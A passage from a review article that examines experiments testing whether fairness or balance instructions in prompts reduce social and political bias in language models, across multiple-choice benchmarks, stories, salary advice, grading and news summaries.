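| with reprompting | 87.4 | 64.7 | 30.9 |
| with reasoning | 98.0 | 71.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B, baseline | 35.9 | 77.3 | 13.4 |
| with reprompting | 42.0 | 67.7 | 18.0 |
| with reasoning | 85.3 | 37.1 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, baseline | 44.9 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| with reprompting | 34.5 | 55.1 | 16.8 |
| with reasoning | 62.0 | 32.7 | 43.3 |

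Reprompting raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 9 points on the ambiguous questions but lowered it by 24 on the others. Mistral with reasoning answered "unknown" to more than half of the questions whose text contained the answer. Reprompting backfired on Llama 2, which named a person more often whether or not the text supported that answer.

Evasion explains only part of the loss in accuracy. When Yang, Zhan and colleagues removed the "unknown" option, Mistral hardly ever refused to answer, but it still got only 66 per cent of the disambiguated questions right with reasoning, compared with 88 per cent without it. The prompt had made it worse at using the information it was given. Llama 2 showed no such loss.

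*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the same trade-off on Llama 3.1 and 3.2, with accuracy improving on ambiguous questions but dropping sharply on disambiguated ones. The high accuracy in Anthropic's 2023 experiment shows that this trade-off is avoidable.

### The same prompts on several models

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of prompt on seven models, using ambiguous BBQ questions. All 28 combinations improved on the baseline, but by very different amounts. Warning the model about the type of bias raised a DeepSeek chat model's score by 20 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.1. Asking the model to reason worked best on five models, while having it rewrite the question before answering worked better on the other two.

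These scores are less impressive than they look because Xu and colleagues counted any answer that went against the stereotype as fair. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score about 50 per cent, and six of the seven baselines scored between 44 and 54 per cent.

*Bias after Prompting*, a study from Apple by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), reached a less favourable conclusion. It examined whether a model's own biases persist when a prompt gives it a task. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, which cover 40 occupations. They measured the bias before prompting by checking which occupation the model gave the higher probability as a continuation of the text. They then presented the same choice as a multiple-choice question, either alone or after three worked examples.

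Their measure, **selection bias**, is the rate at which the model picks an occupation in sentences with a male pronoun, minus the rate in sentences with a female pronoun. If the model picks "mechanic" in 80 per cent of the "he" sentences and 30 per cent of the "she" sentences, the selection bias for mechanics is +50 percentage points. To get one figure for the model, the researchers drop the plus and minus signs and average over all occupations, so that male and female stereotypes do not cancel out.

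That average gives the amount of bias. To see whether the pattern had changed, they correlated the 40 occupation scores before prompting with the 40 scores afterwards. An invented example with three occupations shows why the two measures can disagree:

| | Mechanic | Receptionist | Writer | Amount | Correlation with "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +60 | −60 | −20 | 46.7 | |
| After prompt A | +30 | −30 | −10 | 23.3 | 1 |
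| After prompt B | −30 | +30 | +10 | 23.3 | −1 |

Both prompts halve the bias. Prompt A keeps the old stereotypes at half strength, while prompt B replaces them with their opposites. Neither correlation indicates a fair model. A high correlation can occur with very little bias, and a negative one means only that the bias has reversed.

In all four models the correlation was at least 0.94, even where the amount of bias fell substantially. For example, asking the question directly lowered Llama 3 70B's average from 22.0 to 9.9. Most of the remaining bias was in the ambiguous sentences, where Llama 3 8B averaged 48.7, compared with 7.3 where grammar determined the answer. Worked examples made little difference to the pattern. With up to 100 in the prompt, many chosen to contradict stereotypes, the amount of bias in Llama 3 8B fell as low as 15.1, but the correlation never went below 0.90.

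Sivakumar and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with prompts. They wrote eleven balance instructions and reported the most effective one. They also tested explanation and reprompting, a persona prompt followed by self-correction, and two less familiar methods. One, from *Prompting Fairness* (2024), asks the question first with neutral placeholders and then with the original words. The other opens the prompt with a false counter-stereotype, such as the claim that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. Each cell gives the amount of bias, followed by the correlation.

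| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.8 / 0.98 | 9.9 / 0.94 | 28.2 / 0.97 | 27.8 / 0.98 |
| Balance instruction | 25.8 / 0.96 | 11.8 / 0.94 | 29.7 / 0.98 | 27.1 / 0.98 |
| Explanation | 29.0 / 0.97 | 9.0 / 0.92 | 30.9 / 0.97 | 27.3 / 0.98 |
| Reprompting | 29.6 / 0.97 | 10.6 / 0.95 | 29.6 / 0.97 | 27.2 / 0.98 |
| Persona and self-correction | 28.6 / 0.96 | 9.9 / 0.92 | 30.0 / 0.97 | 28.1 / 0.98 |
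| Neutral placeholders | 5.7 / 0.69 | 6.0 / 0.88 | 18.0 / 0.93 | 16.4 / 0.95 |
| Counter-stereotype, "all" | 18.1 / −0.62 | 29.0 / −0.80 | 15.5 / 0.87 | 15.9 / −0.56 |
| Counter-stereotype, "most" | 9.3 / −0.47 | 18.1 / −0.74 | 12.3 / 0.58 | 19.9 / −0.62 |

The Mistral baseline is doubtful because all its published figures are identical to those for Llama 3 8B, probably because of a copying error. A differently worded baseline in the same study gave Mistral 28.6, which hardly changes the comparison. The choice of baseline matters more for Llama 3 70B. Its baseline was 12.7 with the wording used for the explanation and reprompting tests, and compared with that figure, explanation gave a modest improvement rather than almost none.

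The methods people are most likely to use had little effect. A balance instruction lowered the bias of Llama 3 8B by 2 points and raised that of Llama 3 70B by about the same amount. Explanation and reprompting, which worked well for GPT-3.5 Turbo on BBQ, changed most figures by a point or two in either direction. One version of self-correction failed altogether on Llama 3 70B because the model rewrote the sentences instead of answering the questions.

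Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt worked consistently across models. This is true of the pattern of bias, since neutral placeholders brought the correlation below 0.7, their threshold for a strong one, only in Llama 3 8B, and there only to 0.69. But the same method reduced the amount of bias in all four models, by between about 40 and 80 per cent, which is a success for someone who wants fewer stereotyped answers. Accuracy on the unambiguous sentences did fall in two of the models, from 95 to 90 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 93 to 77 per cent in Falcon.

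The counter-stereotypes are harder to defend. The "all" version is a false statement about who does which job, and it again led to over-correction. On Llama 3 70B, the least biased model at the start, it reversed the direction of the bias and nearly tripled its size. The effect came from the content of the sentence rather than the extra text, since harmless openings such as "all people are alive" left the bias of Llama 3 8B at about 29.

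The researchers suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better to such prompts, but four models are too few to establish that. Llama 3 70B had the best score on a general reasoning test but kept more of its original pattern under neutral placeholders than Llama 3 8B did.

They repeated part of the work on BBQ-lite, a version of BBQ, using Llama 3 8B and unambiguous questions. The correlations before and after prompting ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status. The highest correlations are weak evidence. Age has only two groups, old and not old, and two clusters of points almost always lie close to a straight line. The accuracy figures are more informative and are consistent with what Yang, Zhan and colleagues found. With the persona prompt and self-correction, accuracy on questions about sexual orientation fell from 92 to 54 per cent,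 although every question contained its answer.

### Choosing an answer and writing a text

Fixed answers make these experiments easy to repeat and compare, and they exposed over-correction and evasion that would be difficult to count in an essay. But the ambiguous half of BBQ no longer distinguishes between the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model answered 100 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly with no system prompt. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 answered 98.6 per cent correctly, so a balance instruction has almost no room to improve either score.

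Models still get some of the disambiguated questions wrong. Mythos 5.1 answered 89.9 per cent of them correctly and Sonnet 5 only 72.4 per cent. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. An instruction to be more cautious could make the results of a model like this worse.

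Both datasets also cover a narrow range of bias. They are in English and reflect American stereotypes. WinoBias includes only two genders and uses US employment figures for 2017 to classify jobs as male or female, so accountant counts as a female job and cook as a male one. Neither dataset measures how much space a text gives to each political party.

The larger difficulty is that someone summarising a dispute has to choose facts, names and verbs, and cannot answer "can't be determined" as a model can on BBQ. Xu and colleagues also tested their prompts on open-ended replies at the end of five-turn conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt that did better on BBQ did worse in conversation. A warning about bias did not improve the BBQ score, but it raised the share of unbiased replies from 77 to 89 per cent. Having the model rewrite the prompt raised the BBQ score from 52 to 96 per cent, but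 the share of unbiased replies only from 77 to 79 per cent.

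## Tests on stories and advice

Stories, reference letters and salary advice have no single correct answer, so researchers test a balance instruction by having the model write many texts about different people. The instruction has helped if the texts differ less between groups than those written with the baseline prompt.

The measure applies to the whole set, but the model writes each text separately. When it writes a letter for a woman, it doesn't have the letter it would have written for a man with the same record. It can avoid an obvious stereotype or ignore the person's gender, but it can't check whether it has corrected too little or too much.

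### Stereotypes in stories

The largest of these tests is *StereoTales*, published in May 2026. Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. They used 2,844 prompts in each language, pairing each of 79 descriptions of a character, such as "a person with a low income", with each of 36 situations.

When the prompt didn't mention fairness, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which answer almost every BBQ question correctly. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often. Twelve models made characters who worked in business, finance or law Jewish unusually often, with a lift of 8.8. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that people rate highly in general use produced slightly more harmful associations.

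The harmful associations also varied with the language of the prompt. About half of those a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English stories, for example, tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A balance instruction that works in English could therefore leave other stereotypes in place in Hindi or Dutch.

To test the effect of instructions, Le Jeune and colleagues gave all 23 models a separate set of 3,555 prompts in three versions, including a baseline. The "positive" version added the sentence "Please write this story with a focus on fairness and objectivity." The "negative" version told the model to make sure the story "is unbiased and does not propagate or rely on stereotypes".

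According to the paper's main text, the positive version encouraged diverse and inclusive characters, but the sentence printed in the appendix mentions neither diversity nor inclusion. The appendix is probably right, since it gives the exact wording. The difference matters because a request for diverse characters would tell the model what to change, whereas "objectivity" means little in a made-up story.

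| Prompt | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 393 | 94 |
| Asks for fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Forbids stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The first column counts associations that were significant in at least two models. Asking for fairness changed almost nothing, while forbidding stereotypes cut the total by 17 per cent and the harmful associations by 14 per cent.

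Le Jeune and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test, which is based only on the associations that appear under one prompt but not the other. Of the harmful associations, 64 appeared under both the baseline and the prohibition, 30 only under the baseline and 17 only under the prohibition. If the prohibition had no effect, each of the 47 associations that appeared under only one prompt would be equally likely to be under the baseline or the prohibition. The probability of at least 30 appearing only under the baseline would then be 0.039.

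That is below the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers made three comparisons, and each one increases the risk of a chance result. They therefore multiplied the probability by three, which gave 0.118, so the drop in harmful associations was not significant. The drop in all associations was significant, with 148 appearing only under the baseline, 82 only under the prohibition, and a corrected probability of 0.000024.

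The prohibition therefore almost certainly made the characters less predictable, but the evidence that it removed harmful stereotypes is weaker. The two percentages are similar, so there may have been too few harmful associations for the test to detect a real drop, but nothing suggests that the prohibition worked better on harmful associations than on harmless ones.

Some of the changes between conditions are noise. When the prompt asked for fairness, 17 of the baseline's harmful associations disappeared and 17 others appeared, so the total stayed at 94. An association counts only if its lift is at least 2, so a drop from 2.1 to 1.9 lowers the total by one, but a drop from 8 to 4 doesn't change it.

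Le Jeune and colleagues report that the pattern held across the models, which came from ten companies. This is the broadest evidence in these tests that one instruction can work on many model families. But the significance tests pooled the models, so they do not show that the prohibition worked on each one.

The effect of an instruction to avoid stereotypes also depends on what the model classifies as a stereotype. In the stories, the harmful associations were concentrated in characters' professions, education, employment and income. Models tend to underrate the harm in several of these areas, so the instruction may have the least effect where harmful associations are most common.

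### Salary advice in India

A salary is easier to compare than a story because it is a single number. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for advice on behalf of invented technology workers in India. The questions were about what starting salary or pay rise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge for freelance work.

The 39,150 prompts formed counterfactual pairs. The researchers varied 87 personal details, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. They wrote every prompt in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that is common online.

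They measured the gap between two answers, a and b, as a percentage of their average:

gap = |a − b| ÷ ((a + b) ÷ 2) × 100

If a graduate from a village gets an estimate of 1.0 million rupees from a model and an otherwise identical graduate from a large city gets 1.2 million, the gap is the difference divided by the average of the two, 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or 18 per cent. The gap averaged 20.2 per cent across all nine models. For most models, the largest gaps were between urban and rural users, and gaps by disability were usually among the next largest.

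Nair and colleagues tested a balance instruction on one of the four tasks, estimating a graduate's starting salary. They added "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the system prompt. The table's first column of figures gives each model's mean gap over all four tasks without the instruction. The other columns show how the instruction changed the gap in salary estimates.

| Model | Mean gap, all tasks (%) | English | Hinglish |
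|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1 | slightly smaller | smaller |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8 | slightly smaller | much smaller |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | smaller | smaller |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5 | clearly smaller | smaller |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5 | **larger** | **larger** |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | clearly smaller | smaller |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.5 | smaller | smaller |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7 | very slightly larger | smaller |
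| Sarvam 105B | 37.9 | smaller (46.8 to 34.9) | smaller |

The instruction reduced bias in seven of the nine models in English and eight in Hinglish. Sarvam 105B, developed in India, had the largest drop in both languages, but even with the instruction it was still the most biased model in Hinglish. The instruction increased bias in GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, in both languages. Without the instruction, GLM 5.1's average gap was in the middle of the range, so a user could not have predicted the increase from that figure.

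The gap ignores direction, so a model with erratic answers gets a bad score even if it favours no group. Nair and colleagues checked for this by rewording the questions and ranking the identities by the amounts they received. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in English, the rankings from different wordings had an average correlation of 0.61, so broadly the same groups did well each time. For Sarvam it was −0.08, so a group that did well under one wording was no more likely to do well under another. The instruction may have made Sarvam's answers more consistent without making them fairer.

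Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had moderate gaps but ranked the groups more consistently than any other model. A smaller gap can do more harm than a larger one if it disadvantages the same people every time, but the test of the instruction measured only the size of the gaps.

The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Reasoning made a large difference in several of the multiple-choice experiments, so the same sentence might have a different effect in a product that leaves reasoning on.

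### Grading and job evaluation

Teachers can also ask a model to grade students' work, and a student's writing style may then bias the grade. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then wrote three more versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all 240 versions from 1 to 10.

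The prompt ordered the models not to penalise "grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", and another line forbade penalties for informal or non-standard English. The essays still lost points:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing when Qwen graded mathematics. A grader can check an equation regardless of the wording around it, but an essay's quality is harder to separate from its style.

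Jadhav and colleagues present this as a failure of prompting. The results show that the instructions did not remove the bias, but not whether they reduced it, because every grading prompt included them. Without the instructions, Llama might have taken three points off the informal essays, or only one. The researchers also wrote and scored the answers themselves, so no outside grader confirmed that the informal essays were argued as well as the originals.

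*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests models that evaluate the work of call-centre staff, both with and without reminders about bias in the prompt, a comparison the grading experiment lacks. The reminders generally changed the unfairness scores by 2 to 6 points.

The same study compares bias with ordinary instability. Changing a personal detail altered 5.41 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, against a baseline of 1.33 per cent. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 10.88 and 9.00 per cent, so most of its apparent bias was instability. A change of two points after a reminder could easily be noise in a model like that.

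### Earlier tests on small models

Two studies from 2024 gave less encouraging results. The models they tested are now old, but the experiments show ways an instruction can go wrong.

Furniturewala and colleagues tested GPT-J, Mistral 7B, MPT-Instruct 7B and Llama 2. For their balance instruction, they put a statement beginning "The following text is unbiased" before the text. They also tested a persona prompt and self-correction, with and without the step where the model writes down what its output implies about a group.

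The tests used two main measures. StereoSet contains pairs of sentences, such as one that calls a boy at school rowdy and one that calls him calm. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the ideal score is 50%. The other measure, regard, applies to text that the model writes. A classifier labels each sentence by how favourably it portrays a person, and a group's score is the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. The regard gap is the difference between two groups' scores, averaged over gender, race and sexual orientation, and the ideal gap is zero.

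Each cell gives the StereoSet score, followed by the regard gap.

| Prompt | GPT-J | Mistral | MPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.1 / 0.13 | 63.7 / 0.16 | 65.4 / 0.15 | 64.8 / 0.08 |
| Balance instruction | 66.6 / 0.09 | 65.4 / 0.15 | 67.4 / 0.09 | 66.9 / 0.31 |
| Persona prompt | 66.8 / 0.14 | 64.8 / 0.10 | 65.2 / 0.06 | 63.8 / 0.09 |
| Self-correction | 61.7 / 0.08 | 59.3 / 0.04 | 60.4 / 0.07 | 61.1 / 0.26 |
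| Self-correction with implication | 61.9 / 0.04 | 58.6 / 0.10 | 59.3 / 0.05 | 60.4 / 0.16 |

The balance instruction worsened the StereoSet score in all four models, while both kinds of self-correction improved it by about four to six points. A second round of correction brought almost no further improvement on StereoSet and raised Mistral's regard gap from 0.04 to 0.23. The results were about as good when TinyLlama, a model with only 1.1 billion weights, wrote the implication as when Llama 2 did.

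Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that writing out the implication works best on average, but every prompt they tried increased Llama 2's regard gap, even those that improved its StereoSet score. The researchers generated only about 100 sentences per group, so a change from 0.08 to 0.09 is not meaningful, but the rise to 0.31 is harder to attribute to the small sample. A user who relied on StereoSet would have chosen a prompt that made Llama 2's own writing less fair.

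*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) studied whether biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters portray someone as a leader who takes the initiative (agentic language) or as warm and helpful (communal language). A letter that praises a woman only for helping colleagues may contain nothing negative but still hurt her chances of a senior job.

The researchers generated texts from 5,400 prompts about people of different genders and races. A classifier, which was right on 92 per cent of its test sentences, labelled each sentence agentic or communal. For each group, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. The bias score is the variance of these results across groups, so zero means that all groups received the same mix. Because variance is based on squared differences, doubling every difference between groups quadruples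 the score.

The researchers added a balance instruction that told the model to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". The table gives the overall score before and after this addition.

| Text | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 50.7 → 29.9 | 50.6 → 24.9 | 37.1 → 58.9 |
| Professor reviews | 24.6 → 37.6 | 49.4 → 79.4 | 92.9 → 14.1 |
| Reference letters | 27.9 → 39.1 | 37.5 → 66.9 | 40.4 → 29.1 |

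The instruction increased bias in five of the nine cases. On biographies, it reduced bias in ChatGPT and Mistral but increased it in Llama 3, and on the other two kinds of text the pattern was reversed. The average of all nine scores fell slightly, from 45.7 to 42.2, mainly because of the large improvement in Llama 3's reviews. Wan and Chang are right that such an instruction can make bias worse, but their data do not show that it usually makes it much worse.

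The overall score also hides changes in opposite directions. With the instruction, the gender score for ChatGPT's reference letters fell from 43.6 to 3.2 while the race score rose from 8.0 to 51.4, so checking only for gender bias would have made the instruction look successful.

With the instruction, some texts became more biased in the original direction. In ChatGPT's biographies of Black people, men's lead over women in agentic language grew from 3 to 19 percentage points. Other texts became biased in the opposite direction. In ChatGPT's reviews of white professors, a 6-point lead for men became a 17-point lead for women. Anthropic's 2023 test on law school admissions produced a similar over-correction.

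Wan and Chang suggest that the models may not understand what fair treatment means for language agency. This is plausible because "language agency" is academic jargon, and plainer wording might have worked better.

### Wording and model families

In *StereoTales*, forbidding stereotypes worked better than asking for fairness, but the prohibition was also more specific, because it named a particular fault rather than a general ideal. It is almost the same as the sentence Ganguli and colleagues used on BBQ in 2023, which also mentioned stereotypes. To find out whether wording the instruction as a prohibition matters, researchers would have to compare it with an equally specific positive request, such as one for characters who do not fit stereotypes.

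The other experiments suggest that a prohibition is neither necessary nor sufficient to reduce bias. Nair and colleagues asked only for a fair and unbiased response, and most of their models improved. Wan and Chang ruled out a named kind of bias, but the results were worse more often than not. Jadhav and colleagues listed the exact faults to ignore, but large penalties remained.

One possible explanation is that some instructions are easier than others to carry out within a single text. A model can recognise a stereotyped character in one story, and it can estimate a salary without using the user's caste. But a letter has to describe the person, and the right amount of agentic language depends on other letters that the model hasn't seen. No one has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, it may help to ask for something checkable, such as a letter that mentions two decisions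 the candidate made.

Small changes in wording also matter. Furniturwala and colleagues wrote four versions of their balance instruction and four of their persona prompt. Averaged over the four models, the regard gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 for the instructions and from 0.08 to 0.17 for the personas, with a mean of 0.11 for both types. Wording within each type therefore made more difference than the choice between an instruction and a persona. Experiments that use only one sentence, like those on salaries and reference letters, cannot separate the effect of asking for fairness from the effect of how the sentence is worded.

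Results were more consistent across model families in the 2026 studies than in the 2024 studies. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but the tasks also differed. In the salary test, both Claude models and both GPT models improved, but so did most of the others, so this is weak evidence about families. The exceptions matter more to developers, because if one replaced Kimi K2.5 with GLM 5.1 and kept the same system prompt, a sentence that had reduced the gap between groups would widen it.

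## Tests of balance prompts on news summaries and other conflicting sources

A model that summarises the news has everything it must balance in its prompt, unlike one that writes a reference letter. It can pick out claims that only one side makes and check its draft against the sources. A balance instruction should therefore be at least as likely to work here as on any other task.

Huang and colleagues published the most detailed test in April 2026 and found mixed results. Four other studies tried related prompts on reviews, tweets, news and policy documents. The effects they found range from almost nothing to cutting the measured bias by more than half.

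### Building FairNews

Huang and colleagues started with All the News 2.0, a public collection of about 2.7 million articles from 27 American publications. To find articles about the same event, they compared the vocabulary of articles published within three days of each other, giving more weight to rare words. Two articles that mention "Manafort" therefore match better than two that mention "president". The researchers then removed articles about sport and entertainment, and articles from publishers without an AllSides rating. They merged events that shared articles, and one of them read 30 events to check the grouping.

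FairNews includes an event only if left, centre and right outlets all covered it and the articles together ran to fewer than 5,000 words. This left 181 events with an average of 4.1 articles each. An outlet can slant its coverage by ignoring a story, but the dataset can't be used to study this because it leaves out stories that one side ignored. The word limit excludes the events with the most coverage, which probably include some of the most disputed ones.

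Each of the 13 models summarised every event four times, once with the articles in random order and once each with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first. The baseline prompt alone produced about 9,400 summaries. Article order had no statistically significant effect on the political mix in any of 195 tests, although earlier research had found that models rely too much on whatever comes first. The researchers averaged the four runs.

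### Summaries without a balance prompt

The table gives the average baseline scores on four of the five measures. Higher is better for Neutralisation and lower is better for the rest. Bold marks the best score in each family.

| Model | Neutralisation | Equal Fairness | Ratio Fairness | Entity Sentiment Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.410 | 0.538 | 0.425 | 0.342 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.405 | 0.586 | **0.409** | 0.308 |
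| Gemma 3 12B | **0.489** | **0.481** | 0.540 | **0.287** |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.578 | 0.517 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.416 | **0.569** | 0.509 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.393 | 0.602 | 0.438 | 0.302 |
| Llama 3 8B | **0.441** | 0.590 | **0.413** | **0.287** |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.417 | 0.613 | 0.420 | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.481 | 0.320 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.356 | 0.585 | 0.423 | 0.286 |
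| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.411 | 0.553 | 0.470 | **0.282** |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.360 | 0.578 | 0.412 | 0.301 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | **0.533** | **0.496** | 0.589 | 0.297 |

(For Qwen, the best Ratio Fairness score is the 32B model's 0.412.)

The summaries were far from balanced by these measures. The Equal Fairness gap was close to 0.5 or higher for every model. For 12 of the 13 models, fewer than half of the summary sentences were neutral, although the source articles were only slightly more neutral.

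To test for political lean, Huang and colleagues used only events with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so a fair summary would give each leaning about a third. The centre's share, as measured by the classifier, ranged from 4.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 3B to 22.3 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B. The right's share was more than a third in all 13 models and the largest in ten, reaching 65.6 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. The 7B Qwen model's shares were 44.0 per cent left and 47.8 per cent right, although the researchers describe the Qwen models up to 7B as left-leaning.

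Surprisingly, models from three companies, two American and one Chinese, share these tendencies. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shortage of centrist content comes from similar training text or from the task of summarising. But the same classifier labelled every summary, so the earlier doubts about its centre label apply to this shortage and to the large share labelled right.

The study is best known for finding that medium-sized models are fairer than the largest ones. The table supports this for Llama 3, where the 8B model leads on three of the four measures. Gemma 3 12B also leads on three but has the worst Ratio Fairness score in its family. Qwen 2.5 7B leads only on Entity Sentiment Similarity, and the 72B model scores much better than it on Neutralisation and Equal Fairness.

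Huang and colleagues based the finding partly on radar charts, which plot the five measures around a circle and join the points. They treated a larger enclosed area as better overall performance, but that area depends on the arbitrary order of the measures around the circle. The "largest" models also range from 27B parameters in Gemma to 72B in Qwen, and the researchers limit the finding to comparisons within a model family.

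It is safer to conclude that no model size is fairest on every measure. Of the 13 models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B had the two best scores on Neutralisation and on Equal Fairness, but the two worst on Ratio Fairness. A developer who wants equal space for each side would therefore choose a different model from one who wants to preserve the sources' mix of views.

### What the four prompts did

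In their main text, Huang and colleagues compared prompts on Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested the balance instruction, persona prompt, structured prompt and source labels introduced in the first section. The structured prompt includes an instruction to summarise one-sided articles proportionally. The source-label prompt includes instructions not to infer missing views and to preserve each article's sentiment toward people and groups.

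The source-label prompt also includes an instruction not to even out unequal views, which favors Ratio Fairness and, when the sources are uneven, works against Equal Fairness. It specifies a "concise" summary, while the other prompts specify a "comprehensive" one, so some of its effects may come from length.

Huang and colleagues conclude in their main text that the structured prompt gave the most consistent improvements across the three models. The other prompts improved results on some measures and models and worsened others. Neutralisation, Equal Fairness and Ratio Fairness all changed substantially from the baseline. Entity Sentiment Similarity hardly changed with any prompt on any model, and Entity Coverage fell in all three models. Later sections discuss these last two results.

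In an appendix, the researchers go through the results measure by measure and arrive at a different ranking:

| Prompt | Neutralisation | Equal Fairness | Ratio Fairness | Entity Sentiment Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance instruction | better in most models | mixed | generally better | best of the four |
| Persona prompt | better in most models | mixed | generally better | hard to improve |
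| Structured prompt | smallest gain | mixed | mixed | hard to improve |
| Source-label prompt | largest gain | mixed | mixed | hard to improve |

On this evidence, the structured prompt isn't the best on any measure. The two accounts are compatible if "consistent" means that the structured prompt changed the summaries less, since smaller changes would also mean fewer bad effects. That makes it a cautious choice, and Huang and colleagues recommend it for people who are unsure which prompt to use. Someone with a specific aim might get better results from a different prompt. The plain instruction and the persona look more promising for matching the mix of the sources, even though neither mentions proportions.

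The source-label prompt included a request to keep each article's sentiment toward people and groups. Surprisingly, it did worse on Entity Sentiment Similarity than the plain instruction, which doesn't mention sentiment, and it produced the largest gain in neutral sentences. The prompt also included a request for a neutral tone "when possible", which conflicts with the first request whenever an article is critical of someone. The models seem to have followed the request for a neutral tone more than the request to preserve criticism.

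None of this can be made very precise, because Huang and colleagues present the prompt results as charts and not as tables of scores. They also report no significance tests for the prompts, although they tested the order of the articles thoroughly. The four baseline runs give a rough idea of how much a score varies when the prompt stays the same:

| Model | Neutralisation | Equal Fairness | Ratio Fairness | Entity Sentiment Similarity |
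|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.480–0.500 | 0.471–0.493 | 0.533–0.548 | 0.279–0.296 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.430–0.466 | 0.578–0.598 | 0.411–0.420 | 0.279–0.301 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.408–0.416 | 0.545–0.565 | 0.451–0.491 | 0.272–0.295 |

A change of 0.02 could therefore be due to chance in most of these cells, and in a few, so could a change of 0.04. Averages over four runs vary less, but the effects on Entity Sentiment Similarity were all small, so the prompt that scored best on it may not do so again if the experiment is repeated.

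The study also tested only one wording of each type of prompt, and Furniturewala and colleagues had found earlier that wording can matter more than type. The three models are from 2024 and early 2025, which makes them about two generations old, and none is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

### Defining fairness and counting opinions

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried a more explicit instruction, adding their definition of fairness to the prompt. They tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo with three kinds of source: tweets by men and women about the allergy drug Claritin; positive, neutral and negative Yelp reviews; and tweets about the 2016 US election.

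A summary counted as unfair if any group received less than 80 per cent of its share of the sources. If women wrote half of the tweets, for example, at least 40 per cent of the summary had to reflect their tweets. A second measure compares how far each group falls short on average, and is zero if the amounts are equal.

| Sources | Unfair summaries, baseline | Unfair summaries, with definition | Difference between groups |
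|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 51.1% | 47.5% | 0.17 → 0.98 |
| Yelp reviews | 21.8% | 21.7% | 1.25 → 1.27 |
| Election tweets | 72.7% | 67.0% | 0.54 → 1.03 |

Zhang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but on Yelp it was less than a tenth of a percentage point, and two-thirds of the election summaries were still unfair. The second measure got worse in all three cases. On the Claritin tweets, slightly fewer summaries were unfair, but the remaining unfairness fell more heavily on one gender. A definition in the prompt may reduce the number of errors but make them more systematic, which matters to anyone who reads many summaries from the same tool.

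A definition states the goal but leaves the model to work out how many people hold each view. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) asked the model to first work out how many reviews were positive and how many were negative, and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. They did this because psychologists have found that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities.

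They tested five models on 900 sets of 30 political tweets and 900 sets of eight product reviews. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75/25 in one direction or the other. The table gives the results for political tweets. The score is the gap between the mix of views in the sources and the mix in the summary, so a lower score is fairer.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
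|---|---|---|---|---|---|
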